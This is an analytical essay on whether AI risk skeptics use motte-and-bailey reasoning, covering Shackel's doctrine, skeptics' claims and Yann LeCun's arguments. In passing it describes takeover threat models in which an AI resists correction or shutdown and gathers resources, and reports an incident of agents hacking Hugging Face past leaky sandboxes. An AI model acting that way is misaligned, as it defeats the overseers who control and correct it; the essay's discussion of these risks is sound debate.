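# Motte-and-bailey charges against AI risk skeptics

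## The motte-and-bailey doctrine and the kinds of AI risk skepticism

To make a motte-and-bailey charge is to accuse someone of winning agreement to a bold claim, retreating to a modest one when challenged, and returning to the bold one when the challenge has passed. The name comes from a kind of medieval castle. People who fear a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) make this charge against people who doubt that one is coming, often without using the name. They say the doubters defend claims that hardly anyone disputes, such as that current AI systems make mistakes or that AI companies gain from alarming headlines, while audiences come away believing that catastrophe is impossible or not worth studying.

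"AI risk skeptics" is the usual name for people who doubt that catastrophic risk from AI is likely, near, well supported or a priority, though many of them reject the name. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of a society or of humanity. It includes existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

### The castle and the doctrine

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel, in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), used the motte-and-bailey castle as an analogy to attack postmodernist writers such as Michel Foucault and Richard Rorty. The castle has a stone tower on a mound, the motte, surrounded by pleasant land, the bailey, which is enclosed by a ditch or some other barrier. The tower is dark and dank, so nobody would choose to live there. The ditch can stop a few raiders but is useless against a serious attack. When one comes,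 the defenders retreat to the tower, wait for the attackers to give up, and then return to the land, which is the only reason for having a tower.

A motte-and-bailey doctrine is a body of claims that survives because its adherents move between a strong thesis and a modest one, depending on how hard they are pressed. The strong thesis, called the bailey, is the position they want but can defend only weakly. The modest thesis, called the motte, is one they can defend but do not much want. Someone who cares about the modest thesis for its own sake is therefore a poor fit for Shackel's description.

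The simplest case is what Shackel calls a Troll's Truism, a single, slightly ambiguous statement with one reading that is trivially true and another that is exciting but false. His example in a later post is "morality is socially constructed". It is exciting because it sounds like the radical view that right and wrong are whatever a culture makes them. When challenged, the speaker defends it by saying that "morality" means only people's beliefs about right and wrong, which they of course pick up partly from other people and through language.

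Shackel allows that a whole theory can be a motte-and-bailey doctrine without relying on an ambiguous sentence, just by having a core of dull, defensible claims surrounded by exciting, weakly defended ones. People lost sight of this as the term spread, and began to speak of a motte-and-bailey "fallacy" or of "strategic equivocation". In September 2014, Shackel wrote on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog that a motte-and-bailey doctrine is strictly neither. It is not a fallacy, because a fallacy is an invalid argument and a doctrine is a body of propositions. Nor is it equivocation, which means giving a term two meanings where it should keep one, because a doctrine's adherents can usually move from one proposition to another without changing the meaning of any word.

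A motte-and-bailey doctrine makes fallacies easy to commit. In the crudest, "Motte, therefore Bailey", a speaker offers arguments for the modest thesis as though they supported the strong one. Shackel also thinks, more contentiously, that critics may fault a doctrine even when some adherents voice the modest thesis and others the strong one, because many people can adhere to the same doctrine.

The distinction between equivocation and a motte-and-bailey doctrine matters for AI because the two claims in a typical charge, such as "Current systems are limited" and "AI will not be catastrophic", do not share an ambiguous word. A skeptic who shows that every term kept its meaning has therefore answered a charge of equivocation, but not yet a charge of holding a motte-and-bailey doctrine.

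Most people who use the term got it, directly or not, from the blogger Scott Alexander. Earlier in 2014, Alexander had described the tactic in an essay on social-justice movements, and a reader pointed out that Shackel had already named it. By early August, Pollack (2014), in *Motte And Bailey*, was sharing the essay as one that people often cited. That November, Alexander's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte*, on Slate Star Codex, described the tactic more clearly, as a story about a conversation. Someone makes a bold, controversial statement. When challenged, they claim they only meant an obvious one, and when the argument is over they go back to the bold one. This version is easier to remember than Shackel's, but it also makes the doctrine look like a move in a single argument, and Alexander classes it as a fallacy.

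In the same post, Alexander warns against making the charge too freely. The mirror image of the motte-and-bailey is the "weak man", in which a critic refutes a bad version of a view held by a real but unrepresentative member of a camp, then claims to have refuted the whole camp. Two people who know both terms can accuse each other indefinitely, so Alexander advises dropping the disputed label and naming the specific proposition. One of his examples is about believers in a coming "singularity", not AI risk skeptics. Some of these believers, he wrote, defend the word as meaning only that technology will become unimaginably different, then use it for a very specific scenario in which machine intelligence explodes.

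### What the warnings claim

People who warn of catastrophe do make specific claims. The best-known is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, in which hundreds of AI scientists and executives called in 2023 for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) identifies two main routes to extinction in the literature. One is accident or misuse, such as a small group building a pathogen with expert knowledge it could not have had without AI. The other, more prominent route does not require anyone to intend harm. The argument is that nobody can specify exactly what they want an AI system to do, and that almost any goal gives a system reason to keep itself running and gather resources. AI that can improve AI may also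 quickly reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. When people then notice that the system is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it or shut it down, it uses its greater abilities to resist them.

Experts who warn about AI risk disagree on the odds. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a founder of deep learning, called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. It also reports the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that if anyone builds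 superhuman AI with present methods, everyone dies. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and another prominent voice for safety, told the news agency AFP that fears of extinction do not concern current systems, and that over the next year or two he worries more about human misuse, according to Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. Russell thus shares at least one of the skeptics' modest claims, that today's systems fall short of what a takeover would need.

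### Five things a skeptic may doubt

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy 2021) lists about thirty-five objections to worrying about AI. Yampolskiy thinks the skeptics are wrong and compares the more extreme of them to climate change deniers. But the definition of skepticism he quotes distinguishes how likely the dangers are, how severe they would be, and whether spending resources on safety research is practical. Sorting the objections by subject gives five kinds of thesis.

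Some skeptical claims are about capability. A mild version is that today's systems lack something important. A much bolder one is that superintelligence is impossible or even incoherent, perhaps because intelligence is a bundle of different abilities and not a single quantity that a machine could have more of. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) answer in *AI Survival Stories* that the danger does not depend on superintelligence, since systems of roughly human ability could also threaten humanity.

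Skeptics who raise the objection that Yampolskiy labels "Too Far" accept that superintelligent machines may be dangerous, but argue that such machines are so far off that work on the danger now is wasted.

A skeptic about severity can grant that powerful AI is possible and close, and still expect people to cope. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct one such case, which they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. Before a superintelligence could destroy anyone, humans would have to build it, let it control the resources it runs on, give it access to weapons and fail to switch it off, and at each point they could choose otherwise. The psychologist Steven Pinker advised people worried about a doomsday computer not to build one. Yann LeCun, probably the most prominent skeptic among AI pioneers, expects countermeasures to keep pace. He thinks a personal AI assistant would screen out manipulative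 AI much as a spam filter does junk mail.

Skeptics also question how much priority extinction risk should get. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, warn that focusing on extinction in the distant future may keep society from dealing with the dangers AI poses now. Another version of this objection, which Swoboda and colleagues call the Argument from Human Frailty, is that AI becomes deadly only in combination with human recklessness, malice or bad judgment, which we have reason to curb anyway, so there is little need to spend much on AI takeover scenarios.

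The last kind of thesis concerns the motives of people who warn about AI risk. AFP reported in September 2026 that, with Anthropic and OpenAI both expected to sell shares to the public, some skeptics say frightening talk makes AI look powerful and worth investing in.

None of these commits a person to the others. Cappelen and colleagues make this unusually clear by asking how humanity might survive. They reduce the case for doom to two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then list four possibilities, any one of which would defeat the argument. The science may prove too hard, humanity may ban the dangerous research, powerful systems may have goals that don't lead them to destroy us, or people may reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals would. Someone who relies on the last possibility has conceded that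 extremely powerful AI will exist and that some of it will have goals that would lead it to destroy humanity. Someone who relies on a ban may well be among the most frightened people in the debate.

Some experts combine the theses in ways that a single label hides. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. 42% thought that artificial general intelligence, which Field defines as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, was too far away to be worth worrying about. Only 27% thought that existing methods could produce it, so at least 31% endorsed neither statement. The survey shows that these combinations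 exist, but it is a poor guide to how common each one is, because only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied and opinion on timing has probably moved since.

Individuals can also hold one kind of skepticism without another. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that percentage forecasts of doom are "absolutely unscientific" and that the situation is still controllable, but he also urged governments to act on regulation. Doubts about motive are also separate from doubts about danger. Someone can think that a company exaggerates for money and that its product is dangerous, or that everyone giving the warnings is sincere but mistaken.

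In practice, though, skeptics tend to hold several of these theses together. In one answer to *El País* in 2024, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the idea of AI destroying humanity very unlikely and speculative, doubted that a superintelligent system would fail to care about our values, and said that the focus on existential threats draws attention from what matters now. Her answer combined views about likelihood, how such a system would behave, and priorities. Field also found that the belief that the risks are overstated went along with the beliefs that future AI will be a tool without goals of its own and that people can always turn it off. Someone who hears a skeptic express one of these views has some grounds for guessing that the skeptic holds the others, but the guess may be wrong.

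In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to extract arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found at least one unstated premise behind 76% of the conclusions. They then compared optimists with pessimists on existential risk and looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two sides settled everything else. Only 19% of these were about present facts, half of what the share of factual premises in the arguments would predict. Two thirds were about causation or the future. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, agree about the current state of the technology and both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether anyone could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a cross-section of the field, but if the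 pattern holds more widely, establishing facts about current systems will seldom settle disagreements about future risk.

### Four pairs of claims

Four pairs of claims recur in the accusations against skeptics. Critics say that skeptics want audiences to accept the strong thesis in each pair but retreat to the modest one. In the third pair, "diffusion" means the spread of a technology into use by people, firms and governments.

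| Modest thesis (the motte) | Strong thesis (the bailey) | Change of subject between them |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI systems are limited. | AI will not be catastrophic. | From present capability to future severity |
| AI's present harms matter. | Catastrophic risk from AI is a distraction. | From the priority of one problem to the priority of another |
| AI is a normal technology, and its effects arrive through gradual diffusion. | Catastrophic risk from AI calls for no special concern. | From timing to severity and priority |
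| AI companies profit from alarm. | The risk is hype. | From motive to the truth of the warnings |

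## What a motte-and-bailey charge has to prove

A person can believe that current AI systems are limited and also that AI will never cause a catastrophe, and can have reasons for both beliefs. Finding both claims in one skeptic's writing therefore proves nothing yet. The charge is about how the skeptic moves between them, and a critic who makes it has to show five things:

1. The speaker asserted the strong thesis or clearly conveyed it.
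2. The modest thesis does not entail the strong one. The modest thesis could be true and the strong one false.
3. The speaker offered no adequate bridging premise, meaning a further claim that would make the strong thesis follow from the modest one.
4. When someone challenged the strong thesis, the speaker fell back on the modest one.
5. The speaker later used the strong thesis again.

A motte-and-bailey charge does not have to prove bad faith. People can switch between two versions of a view without noticing, although Shackel writes of trickery and dishonesty. A commenter under *Against accusing people of motte and bailey*, a post on the forum LessWrong, admits to doing this in private thought "far more often than is comfortable". A critic who says that the speaker did it on purpose has to prove that too.

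### Why the charge needs a record

The best evidence that someone asserted the strong thesis is a dated quotation, which is sometimes easy to find. For example, the summary of Stephen Messer's *Fortune* column *The death of humanity* (2026) begins "It is not coming."

A critic can also easily show that the modest thesis does not entail the strong one, because almost no argument about the future is conclusive. AI systems could, for example, remain limited until the year before a catastrophe. The charge therefore depends mostly on whether the speaker offered an adequate bridging premise. Such a premise has to connect the two claims, and the speaker has to state it plainly enough for an opponent to attack it. It does not have to be true, or every skeptic who argued from a false premise would be guilty of a motte-and-bailey rather than just a mistake. To show that a speaker never offered such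 a premise, a critic has to read the speaker's work widely, since the premise may be in the book that a newspaper column was promoting.

A retreat requires a challenge to the strong thesis and a reply that defends only the modest one. A speaker who discusses today's chatbots because an interviewer asked how good they are has not retreated. The return to the strong thesis is usually harder to document. The speaker may repeat it outright or only rely on it, for example by telling a legislature to drop all work on catastrophic risk, which the modest thesis alone would not justify.

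A critic has to show that the writer retreated from a bold claim and later returned to it, so the critic needs statements from several dates. A bold sentence and a cautious one in the same article do not show that the writer gave up either claim under pressure or went back to it. If the cautious claim came first and the bold one a year later, the writer may have become more confident. A writer can also legitimately return to the bold claim with a new argument for it.

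Two political interviews show that an accusation of inconsistency is harder to escape when the accuser has a record of the earlier statement. *The reasonableness of responses to an accusation of inconsistency*, a chapter of a University of Amsterdam thesis, analyses exchanges in which the BBC's Jon Sopel accused British politicians of contradicting themselves. In December 2007 the Conservative Alan Duncan said that his party wanted approval for nuclear sites and designs. Sopel played a recording from the previous year in which Duncan had called nuclear power a last resort. Duncan could not deny the words, so he complained that it was "unhelpful to get hooked on two words". In November 2006 Sopel pointed out to William Hague that the Conservatives had supported identity cards two years earlier. Hague replied that they had supported the principle, subject to the details, and Sopel had no recording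 to check this.

The chapter calls Hague's reply a dodge because the original claim must have been one of plain support, since otherwise Sopel would not have made the accusation or Hague could easily have denied it. This is a bad inference because it relies on the accusation to establish the original claim, when the accuracy of the accusation is what is in dispute. If the Conservatives said in 2004 that their support depended on the details, Hague was only reminding Sopel of that. Their 2004 statements would settle the question, and a critic who makes this charge against an AI skeptic likewise needs evidence of what the skeptic originally said.

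### Conveying a claim without stating it

Many skeptics never state the strong thesis, but their critics say they imply it. The philosopher H. P. Grice used the term "implicature" for what a speaker means by saying something else. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb replies, "I have to work." She hasn't said she isn't going, but Alan will naturally understand that she isn't. If she does have to work but plans to go anyway, she has misled him without saying anything false.

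In an interview about AI, what an answer implies can depend on the question. Suppose a host asks whether AI could wipe out humanity, and the guest replies, "These chatbots still invent court cases." Listeners will hear that as a no. If the host had asked whether lawyers should use chatbots, the same reply would have implied nothing about extinction. A critic who says the guest implied the strong thesis therefore has to quote the question as well as the answer.

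Barb could have avoided misleading Alan by adding, "But I might be able to leave early." Grice called this cancelling the implicature. The guest could do the same by adding, "but I don't know what AI will be able to do in ten years." Sometimes the setting alone cancels an implicature. Few people would read a technical paper on the error rates of this year's chatbots as a forecast about human survival.

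A disclaimer rules out only the reading it denies. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* says near its start that to view AI as normal "is not to understate its impact", and it counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. This rules out reading "normal" as "minor", but leaves open whether catastrophic risk deserves special concern.

The caveat cancels the implicature if the speaker adds it straight away, to the same audience. If they add it three weeks later, to a single critic, everyone else is left with the original impression, so "I never said that" may be true and still be a retreat. Another commenter under *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* suggests asking whether the speaker would publicly tell their own side that the strong claim is false. That asks too much of a skeptic who is unsure about the future, but it is fair to ask them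 to say publicly that they are unsure.

Critics can also find implicatures that aren't there. "Some athletes smoke" normally conveys that not all athletes do, and the usual explanation is that the speaker would have said "all" if "all" were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same reasoning would show that the speaker is denying that several athletes smoke, which hardly anyone who says the sentence means. People also say less than they might because they don't know any more. In one of Grice's examples, a traveller asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France", which suggests that the person answering doesn't know the town. A skeptic who talks only about present systems may be conveying that future ones will be safe, or just that they have no idea whether they will be. The critic can't tell which from the silence alone, but what the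 skeptic did when other people reported them as denying the danger can help the critic decide.

### One conversation in three versions

An honest speaker and an evasive one can look similar. In an invented example, a columnist called Rao tells a conference panel, "AI isn't going to wipe anyone out." An engineer on the panel asks how Rao can know that about systems nobody has built yet.

In one version Rao answers, "All I'm saying is that chatbots make things up. You don't dispute that, do you?" The engineer doesn't, and the discussion moves on. In May, Rao says on the radio that AI isn't going to wipe anyone out, and adds that an engineer tried to dispute this in March without success. This is a true motte-and-bailey because Rao stated the strong thesis, defended a different one that doesn't entail it, gave no argument connecting the two, and then returned to the strong thesis as if the engineer's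 challenge had failed.

Now suppose Rao answers, "I put that too strongly. I meant the chatbots people use now, and they make things up. I don't know what will exist in twenty years." In May the radio host introduces Rao as someone who thinks AI can't be dangerous. Rao corrects the host and repeats the narrower claim. Rao has fallen back on the modest thesis here too, but this is an honest clarification, because Rao has given up the strong thesis and kept to that when it would have been easy to let the introduction pass.

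Or Rao might answer with an argument. Rao says that chatbots make things up because of how companies train them, and that any system given the same kind of training will do it too. To take over the world, a system would have to get thousands of facts right, and one that makes things up would get some of them wrong and give people time to stop it. In May, Rao repeats both the claim and the argument on the radio.

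The engineer has plenty to attack in this argument. Companies may find other ways to train AI, a system could check its facts before acting, and human conspirators have seized power despite being wrong about many things. The argument may well be bad, but its premises are explicit, so if the engineer refutes one, listeners can see that the strong thesis has lost that support.

Rao opens every conversation with the same sentence, so that sentence can't show whether Rao is using a motte-and-bailey. Rao's reply doesn't always show it either. If the Rao who said "I put that too strongly" had gone on the radio in May and denied that there was any danger, the apology would have turned out to be a retreat to the motte.

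### What people mistake for a motte-and-bailey

Rao openly holds both theses and argues for the inference between them. People who warn about AI also have to choose between hiding the strong thesis and stating it. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse*, another LessWrong post, takes seriously the complaint that some of them win agreement to simple statements about danger as a first step towards policies that lack consensus, such as giving global institutions a monopoly over AI. It suggests, among other things, being clear about what the bailey is. It credits the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, with mostly doing so, for example by openly stating its position, which some may find alarming, that countries should be willing to go to war over illegal data centers.

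People who change their minds also end up defending something different from what they first said. In 2023 Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, argued that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were not going to destroy the human race. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, from February 2026, Smith still defends a smaller claim, that the models of early 2023 were no such threat because they could only talk to people. Although this looks like a retreat to a modest thesis, Smith doesn't pretend that the smaller claim was the whole of the 2023 argument. Smith calls it "a big miss" not to have foreseen that these models would write software, and now worries that AI could starve people by disabling the code that runs farm machinery.

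Borretti's *The Education of a Doomer* (2026) is more methodical, explaining for each subject what he used to believe, why he believed it and why he stopped. A briefer acknowledgment is also enough, such as Fukuyama's statement in *Delegation and Destruction* that learning more has led him to "better appreciate the real dangers". All three became more worried, but a skeptic who replaces a bold claim with a modest one can be just as open about the change.

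Someone who is correcting a misreading has nothing to withdraw, and will probably sound more annoyed than apologetic. Readers can check whether the person's earlier words support the correction. If the earlier words conflict with the later ones, *The reasonableness of responses to an accusation of inconsistency* sets three requirements for rewording a claim fairly: the speaker must leave the critic free to keep objecting, give up one of the conflicting claims altogether, and be clear.

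A fair critic also has to allow for evidence against the charge. *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* describes a conversation in which someone claims that LessWrong's approach to rationality means basing all your thinking on explicit calculations. When shown articles from the community that also recommend using emotion and intuition, the accuser replies that those are just the motte. No quotation can then disprove the charge, because the accuser treats every denial as part of the trick. A critic can avoid this by saying in advance what evidence from the speaker's writing would disprove the charge.

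Headlines can mislead critics because they are often bolder than the text and often written by someone else. Claire Lehmann's Quillette interview with Jerry Kaplan (2026) has the heading "Jerry Kaplan on AI Doomers" on the page, but its title for search engines and social media is *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*. Critics should quote Kaplan's own words to show what he claims.

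Franzen (2026), *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is a harder case, since the headline is in the first person and adds that readers shouldn't be worried either. But in the article's summary, Franzen is "not so worried" about AI killing everyone as about people using AI to oppress and kill each other. Someone could agree with that and still be quite worried about extinction. A critic who called the headline the bailey and the summary the motte would be basing the charge on two lines published together, with no challenge in between.

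Caveats also disappear as other people retell a claim. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse*, quoting an earlier post, calls this "hedge drift". The speaker isn't responsible for every retelling, but the earlier post suggests that some speakers may want the caveats to disappear, because others then spread the bold version while they only have to defend the careful one. To show that a speaker wanted this, a critic would need evidence that the speaker knew about the bold version and encouraged it, or at least passed up easy chances to correct it.

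Sometimes the critic has supplied the strong thesis, which makes the charge a straw man. Shackel's 2005 paper shows how easily this can happen. One of its examples of a retreat comes from the literary theorist Stanley Fish, who wrote that sociologists of science of course think the world is real, and that only our vocabularies for describing it are socially constructed. But the paper's source for the strong thesis, that no external world exists independently of humanity, is a quotation from Alan Sokal, the physicist who wrote a hoax article to mock such views. Some constructivists may well have believed that thesis, but a parody can't show that they did.

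*Charity Principles in Philosophical Argumentation* (2025) argues that principles of charity, which tell readers how generously to interpret an argument, are practical rules as well as moral ones. That seems right here, because a critic who refutes a claim the speaker never made learns nothing about the speaker's actual claim.

Moving the goalposts is also different, because the speaker changes the evidence they demand. Suppose a skeptic promises to take the danger seriously once AI can write working software without help. AI then does so, and the skeptic asks for an AI that can run a company. The skeptic has not retreated to a weaker claim. They still claim that AI will not be catastrophic, and only demand stronger evidence before giving that claim up. This can be honest too, if the skeptic explains why the old test turned out to measure the wrong thing.

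### Is the diagnosis "invariably fatal"?

Shackel wrote in 2005, and repeated in 2014, that diagnosing a philosophical doctrine as a motte-and-bailey is "invariably fatal". His reason was that people who know the doctrine can then see that it survived only because its defenders switched back and forth between its two positions.

A motte-and-bailey charge is too strong if the critic has found only a bold claim with a safer one behind it, because most serious positions look like that. A scientist may be sure of some measurements, fairly confident about what they mean, and only hopeful about a larger theory. Under hard questioning, the scientist will sensibly fall back on the measurements. A scientist who stays there has made a concession, and one who returns a year later with better evidence for the theory has given the critics what they asked for.

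How defensible a claim is also depends on who is defending it. A journalist who can't answer a technical question about AI may fall back on a simpler claim, while a specialist with the same opinion could have answered the question. Showing that the journalist retreated therefore doesn't refute the specialist's argument.

Shackel's wording does allow a reply. He says that the doctrine's survival "required a systematic vacillation", which is a much stronger claim than saying it had a fallback. If a doctrine did depend on its adherents' dodging, exposing the dodge would leave it without support. But the critic has to show that the doctrine depended on it. A skeptic who dodges the same question five times has shown only that he or she lacks a good answer, or at least hasn't given one, and someone else may have one. The diagnosis reliably defeats only a particular speaker's case, so "invariably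 fatal" overstates its effect.

A doctrine's strong thesis could be true even if the doctrine has no good defenders. Shackel first argues that Foucault redefines "truth" in a way that provides a safe fallback, then argues separately that Foucault's theory is false if it really is about truth. Suppose that a belief is true whenever a society produces it through its ordered procedures. People in Ptolemy's time produced the belief that the sun goes round the earth, so that belief was true. But it could be true only if the sun did go round the earth, which it didn't, so the theory is false. Shackel intends this argument, rather than the charge of redefinition, to refute the theory, though one can dispute whether it is fair to Foucault.

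A critic who catches an AI skeptic in a motte-and-bailey would also need a separate argument to refute the claim that AI will not be catastrophic. That claim is much harder to refute than a theory of truth because it is a prediction, and it could come true for reasons the skeptic never mentioned, such as a ban on the dangerous research.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will not be catastrophic, and raises that to 90% after hearing Rao on the radio in May. If the listener then learns what happened on the panel in March, the sensible response is to go most or all of the way back to 60%. Dropping to 10% would treat a failed argument for safety as evidence that AI will be catastrophic.

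One could argue for going a little below 60%, because Rao did not answer the engineer. That is some evidence that no good answer exists if Rao knew the subject well and had every reason to reply, but hardly any if Rao was a columnist caught unprepared.

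## From "current systems are limited" to "AI will not be catastrophic"

Like Stuart Russell, many people who fear an AI catastrophe are afraid of the systems that companies will build next, not of today's.

The modest thesis about current systems does little to support the claim that AI will not be catastrophic, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose today's systems carry no risk of catastrophe, but each of the next five generations carries an independent 2% risk. The chance of getting through all five is 0.98^5, or about 90.4%, which leaves a 9.6% chance of catastrophe.

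A skeptic can fairly dispute the other numbers. If the risk per generation is 0.01%, the total is only about 0.05%. The risks may not be independent either. If the only danger is a flaw that all five generations would share and that would be fatal the first time, then after surviving the first generation, the other four would be safe, and the total would be 2%. But a skeptic who argues this way is now arguing about future systems, as the strong thesis requires.

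A skeptic can supply the missing premise by claiming either that the limits will last or that systems without them will be safe. New results can refute the first claim at any time, while the second is much harder to test before such systems exist. Slow diffusion is a separate reason for calm, since it could hold even if the limits disappeared.

### Limits that went and limits that stayed

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids change according to a hidden rule, then has to apply the rule to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3%. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026). A skeptic who wrote in May 2025 that AI was bad at this kind of reasoning was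 right, but anyone who predicted from this that it would stay bad was wrong by the end of 2026. The 3% score did not show that o3's successors would be safe, and the new score does not show that Astra is dangerous.

Other limits have lasted. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports that, on a test of factual knowledge, Astra at its highest effort setting gave a wrong answer instead of admitting it did not know on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. Machines also still struggle with the physical world. According to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that no robot can do what a ten-year-old does without training, and that no car can drive itself in all conditions.

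Michael Borella, writing on the website Patent Docs in March 2026, cites limits like these to argue that the AI apocalypse is "almost certainly not coming". Large language models work by predicting a likely next piece of text, so in his view false statements are inherent in the design. Better training reduces them, but he sees no credible way to eliminate them. He adds that developers are running out of text to train on and that enlarging the models brings smaller gains than it used to. He imagines an AI system managing the construction of a nuclear power plant. At an error rate of 2%, it would get about 200 of every 10,000 decisions wrong. He argues that nobody could tolerate this, so humans will stay in charge of anything critical.

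Borella states the premise that links today's limits to his conclusion. He thinks the limits belong to the architecture and that more of the same will not remove them. That premise can be checked, and some of the evidence goes against it. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports a guessing rate of only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Argon is also a language model, so the architecture alone cannot explain Astra's 59%, although a model can also lower its rate by declining questions it would have got right. Borella also writes that language models will lack the insight of a great scientist because they tend towards the average of what people have written. By October, even LeCun was making an exception for mathematics and software when he listed what AI could not do.

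Whether unreliable AI is safe depends as much on people as on machines. Borella assumes people will refuse to hand critical systems to software that makes mistakes, and he expects lawsuits, regulation and public anger to restrain AI where engineering does not. He may be right, but he also says the present alarm has the hallmarks of a moral panic, and alarm is a major cause of regulation.

### Yann LeCun

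LeCun has made both the modest claim and the strong one for years. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, quotes a Facebook post in which LeCun called an AI apocalypse "extremely unlikely" and said that any risk of one was at least a few decades off. LeCun wrote that robots could take over only if people made many stupid engineering mistakes and disregarded safety, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no off switch and no brakes. He labelled the post as not really serious. Muehlhauser takes the joke to be the ending, where LeCun proposes building a specialised AI to destroy any malevolent one.

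Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that LeCun said "decades away" as though it were a point of disagreement, when Muehlhauser and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had been saying the same thing. Muehlhauser does not call this a motte-and-bailey, but his complaint is close to that charge, because LeCun was arguing against his opponents with a claim they accepted. Muehlhauser also complained that LeCun was answering a fear of malevolent machines, which Muehlhauser said nobody he knew had. He quoted Stuart Russell's version of the worry, which is that a system told to optimise a few things will often push everything else to extremes, including things people care about and forgot to mention.

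In TIME's 2023 interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun says there is "certainly no existential risk with current AI systems". Of his interviews, this one looks most like a motte when that sentence is read alone. TIME reports that he had also dismissed existential fears as "preposterous", and a critic could treat the two remarks together as proof of a motte-and-bailey. But the interviewer next asked why he was so sure that the technology would not threaten the world, which is the kind of challenge that should drive someone back to the motte. LeCun responded by talking about superintelligence instead of repeating that current systems are harmless.

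The first of his two arguments is that safe design is ordinary engineering. Nobody in 1960 would have put a thousand people on an untested jet for a transatlantic flight, and it took decades of fine tuning to make airliners as safe as they are. He thinks AI will become safe in the same way, with objectives hard-wired into the system so that it cannot produce an output that violates them. Writing these guardrails would be somewhat like writing laws for people.

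TIME's editors inserted a note at this point to say that the trial and error behind aviation safety had killed thousands of passengers. The analogy is weak because engineers survived to learn from each crash, while the people LeCun was answering fear an accident that would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Laws are not a very reassuring model either, since people break them and find loopholes in them. LeCun himself acknowledged that engineers had not begun to solve the problem because they did not yet have a good design for a superintelligent system, which means he was confident in a design that did not exist.

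The second argument is that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. LeCun says that the people who want to lead are mostly not the smartest, and that the urge to dominate belongs to social species with hierarchies. Orangutans, which are intelligent but solitary, lack it. On Twitter he compared future AI to brilliant staff who work for a less brilliant politician and don't want the politician's job.

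This is a good answer to the claim that clever machines would crave power, but it doesn't address the argument Muehlhauser had put to him seven years earlier, that a system gathers resources because they help with whatever it is doing. The orangutans are also an awkward example, since people have brought them close to extinction mostly to get land, without any wish to dominate them.

Ten years after the Facebook post, LeCun is still not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. The headline applies "zero concerns" to extinction, but in the article the phrase refers to recent incidents with AI agents. In one of them, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents had done exactly what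 they were asked to do, and he blamed the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, which he said were leaky and horribly designed.

That explanation weakens his older argument. In 2016 he thought a catastrophe was unlikely because it would take so many stupid mistakes, but he now says that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. The fact that mistakes are preventable offers little reassurance if laboratories don't prevent them. His explanation also fits the problem Russell described, in which a system does exactly what it was asked and produces results that nobody wanted.

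LeCun came nearest to a retreat at Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had called for a slower race to build the most advanced models, for fear of losing control of them. According to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026), LeCun answered that language models are very limited and not a viable path to humanlike intelligence. Those limits are reassuring only if there is no other path, and LeCun's own company, AMI Labs, is trying to get past them with "world models", which are supposed to learn how the physical world behaves and predict the consequences of actions. If AMI Labs succeeds, LeCun will no longer be able to rely on the limits, and his case will rest entirely on the premise that systems without them will be safe.

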